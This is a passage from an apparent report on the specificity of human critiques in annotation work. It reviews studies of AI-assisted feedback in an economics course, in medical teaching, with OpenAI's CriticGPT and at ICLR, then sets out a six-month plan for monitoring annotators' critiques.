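Timing may explain why feedback seemed to help the product reviewers and not the journal's new reviewers. The product reviewers could apply a comment a few minutes later, whereas the journal's new reviewers each wrote about ten reviews over up to four and a half years. Houry and colleagues suggest that people need prompt, detailed feedback and a quick chance to practise. An annotation project can offer both, because someone who gets a note on one critique can use it in the next.

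### What forms can and can't guarantee

A prescribed format is the easiest remedy to apply, since software can enforce it on every critique, and it does set a minimum level of detail. When Kutlu and colleagues gave no guidance on length, workers tended to paste in excerpts too short to explain their labels. Asking for two or three sentences mostly solved the problem.

A minimum length works less well when people write their own text. An annotator with 20 words to say about a response must add 30 more to meet HelpSteer3's 50-word minimum. At 30 words a minute, that takes a minute the annotator could have spent checking a date.

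Separate boxes for the fault, location, reason and change ask for the right things, but annotators can fill them with stock text too:

| Box | Stock answer | Specific answer |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | Lacks clarity | Wrong boiling point for ethanol |
| Location | Throughout | Third paragraph |
| Reason | Readers may be confused | It is 78 °C, not 87 °C |
| Change | Make it clearer | Correct the figure |

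Both answers would pass a check for empty boxes.

Libraries of approved comments have a similar weakness. While preparing their study of an economics course, Lu, Ju and colleagues found that teaching assistants often reused comments from earlier semesters (*AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions*, 2026). One student proposed a tax without discussing how large it should be. The teaching assistant's comment, partly copied from the library, asked for a "thoughtful, well-reasoned solution", which matched the marking scheme but would fit almost any weak essay.

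### Teaching assistants with AI suggestions

Lu and colleagues then tested whether AI could make such comments more specific. Their trial involved 354 students and 11 teaching assistants at the University of Michigan. For each item in the marking scheme, GPT-4o highlighted the relevant sentences, judged whether the essay met the requirement and drafted a comment. The teaching assistants could insert the draft, edit it or write their own. Some used AI on the first assignment and the rest used it on the second.

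Students who got AI-assisted feedback revised their essays better, by 0.50 standard deviations, or 5 points out of 100. Final scores had a standard deviation of 17 points, so the gain was only about 0.3 of the spread between essays, and the 0.50 presumably uses a narrower measure of spread. A later test of what students had learned showed no difference, and the assistants saved no time.

GPT-4o also scored the essays, using the same procedure that produced the suggestions. A student could therefore gain points by adding what GPT-4o rewarded, even where it had misapplied the marking scheme. An expert agreed with 85% of its judgments on a sample of 60 essays, but this agreement rate doesn't show whether its mistakes favoured one group.

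The feedback itself changed in several ways:

| Average per essay | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 157 | 286 |
| Comments naming a problem | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| Comments offering a solution | 4.8 | 5.5 |
| Summaries | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Share of problem and solution comments a student could act on | 76% | 89% |

The word count rose by 82%, but the number of problems named rose by only 13%, so much of the extra text did not name additional problems. Some comments did become more specific. One assistant without AI told a student to consider the solutions discussed in class, while an assistant with AI asked another student what would happen if insulin, the subject of the essay, were priced at its marginal cost.

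### Written feedback from spoken comments

Talwalkar, Chartash and colleagues randomly assigned 13 instructors at Yale to write feedback with or without AI (*Ambient AI Scribes to Create Educational Feedback Notes for Medical Students*, 2026). Every instructor watched students interview actors playing patients and gave the students feedback aloud. In the AI group, software transcribed the session, GPT-4o summarised what the instructor had said, and the instructor edited the summary.

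AI-assisted notes had a median of 312.5 words and a median quality score of 3 out of 5, compared with 45.5 words and a score of 2 for notes written without AI. The scale gives a point for each element present, including enough context to identify the patient and a statement that the student took a medical history. These two elements account for nearly half of the difference in scores between the groups, although neither gives the student new information.

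AI-assisted notes were 24 percentage points more likely to explain how the student had done something well or could improve it. The raters weren't supposed to know which notes were AI-assisted, but they guessed correctly for 90 of 94, so their opinion of AI may have affected the scores.

Instructors also had to correct the AI. Of the 117 statements in eight unedited summaries, eight misrepresented the session and two described things that hadn't happened. Editing fixed seven of the eight misrepresentations but neither of the invented statements. Instructors found the work about equally demanding with and without AI, perhaps because they had to copy text between three programs.

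### Human, model and joint critiques at OpenAI

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) studied critiques much closer to those in annotation projects. The human critics came from the pool of contractors who helped train ChatGPT, and they took about 50 minutes per critique. The results are now dated, because CriticGPT, the model the team trained to criticise code, belonged to the GPT-4 family and today's models are much stronger.

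Contractors who didn't know whether a person or the model had written a critique preferred the model's 63% of the time on code with naturally occurring mistakes. The model also caught more of the bugs that other contractors had deliberately inserted. McAleese and colleagues think the main reason is that people working alone made fewer comments.

Contractors wrote the joint critiques starting from the model's text. These critiques were more comprehensive than those people wrote alone. They contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than the model's own critiques, but more than the human ones. Contractors often kept the model's comments unchanged or deleted them, and less often added new ones. Because they mainly filtered the model's comments, a joint critique mostly reflects the problems the model found. This is fine for finding bugs, but less useful to a developer who is paying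 to learn what people think.

### More specific or just more fluent?

AI can make vague feedback specific if it has a source for the details. At Yale the source was what the instructor had said aloud, in Michigan it was the essay and a detailed marking scheme, and at OpenAI it was the model's own reading of the code. If Marta gives a model only "some parts are unclear", it can write the same thing at greater length, or it can look for the unclear parts itself and produce a critique that may be specific but is no longer based on her judgment.

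The Yale method seems the most promising for preserving human judgment. Annotators could talk through a response as they read it, and a model could turn their remarks into a critique. This would help people who notice faults but are too tired to write them up, though not people who have stopped noticing them.

A model can also comment only after the person has written something. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (2025) describes a language model that gave feedback on more than 20,000 reviews at the AI conference ICLR, including pointing out vague or generic criticism. The model posted three or four comments an hour after a reviewer submitted a review, and the reviewer could revise the review or ignore the comments.

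A semester or a single workshop is too short to show whether people would still check AI suggestions carefully after six months. A project that relies on the suggestions would have to test this as it goes along.

### A monitoring plan for six months

Suppose a project has 40 annotators who each write 30 critiques a day, at ten minutes each, for 130 working days. That makes 156,000 critiques and 26,000 hours of work. The plan below would use less than 5% of that time.

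**What to log.** Besides the annotator, time, order, guideline version and vendor, the project should record:

- which model wrote the response
- breaks and skipped tasks
- whether the annotator typed the text, pasted it or accepted a suggestion

It should tell annotators what it records, and that some tasks are checks.

Each month, graders score 50 critiques per annotator as specific or not, 25 from the first hour of the day and 25 from the last. The graders see the critiques undated and in random order, mixed with some from the first month to reveal any drift in their own scoring. At two minutes per critique, this takes 400 hours over the project.

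In their first month, all annotators judge the same 60 anchor items, mixed in with their ordinary tasks. They judge 30 of them again in the third month and the other 30 in the sixth, so nobody sees an item more than twice. This takes 800 hours.

Having a second annotator review one in ten of the responses in which the first found nothing wrong can help detect the decline. At OpenAI, a second contractor found serious problems in about 6% of answers that the first had called flawless. If a project's own rate of missed problems doubles after the first month, annotators may have stopped looking for them.

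The thresholds for action have to allow for chance variation. If 70% of Marta's critiques are specific, two monthly samples of 50 can differ by 18 percentage points even if she hasn't changed. With a threshold of 20 points, a project that acted after one bad month would wrongly suspect about three of its 40 annotators over the six months. Waiting for two bad months in a row reduces the expected number of false suspicions to below one. The average for all 40 annotators varies much less, so a 5-point fall in that average is worth acting on at once.

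| What changes | Threshold | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critiques from the last hour are less specific than those from the first | 5 points across the project | Fatigue | Add a paid break on randomly chosen days and compare |
| Specificity falls on new responses but not on anchor items | 5 points across the project | Better responses, with less to criticise | Collect harder requests and leave the annotators alone |
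| Specificity falls on anchor items too | 5 points across the project | Satisficing or habit | Require quotations, add a checklist and give feedback the same day |
| One person's specificity falls | 20 points, two months running | Lost interest, or a change in their tasks | Read the critiques, then talk to the person |
| Grades on anchor items move | 0.1 across the project or 0.3 for one person, on a scale from 0 to 4 | Drift | Discuss examples together and correct earlier grades for severity |
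| Annotators accept more false suggestions | 10 points across the project | Too much trust in AI | Show suggestions only after they have written their own critique |

The last row applies only if the project offers AI suggestions. The project would plant one false suggestion per annotator per day, record whether the annotator deletes it, and keep those critiques out of the training data.

The grade thresholds assume that a steady annotator's two grades for the same item differ at random, with a standard deviation of 0.8. Even if this is true, about two in 40 steady annotators would cross the individual threshold by chance in each round, so crossing it is a reason to review an annotator's work, not to dismiss them. The project should replace the assumed 0.8 and 70% with its own figures as soon as it has them.
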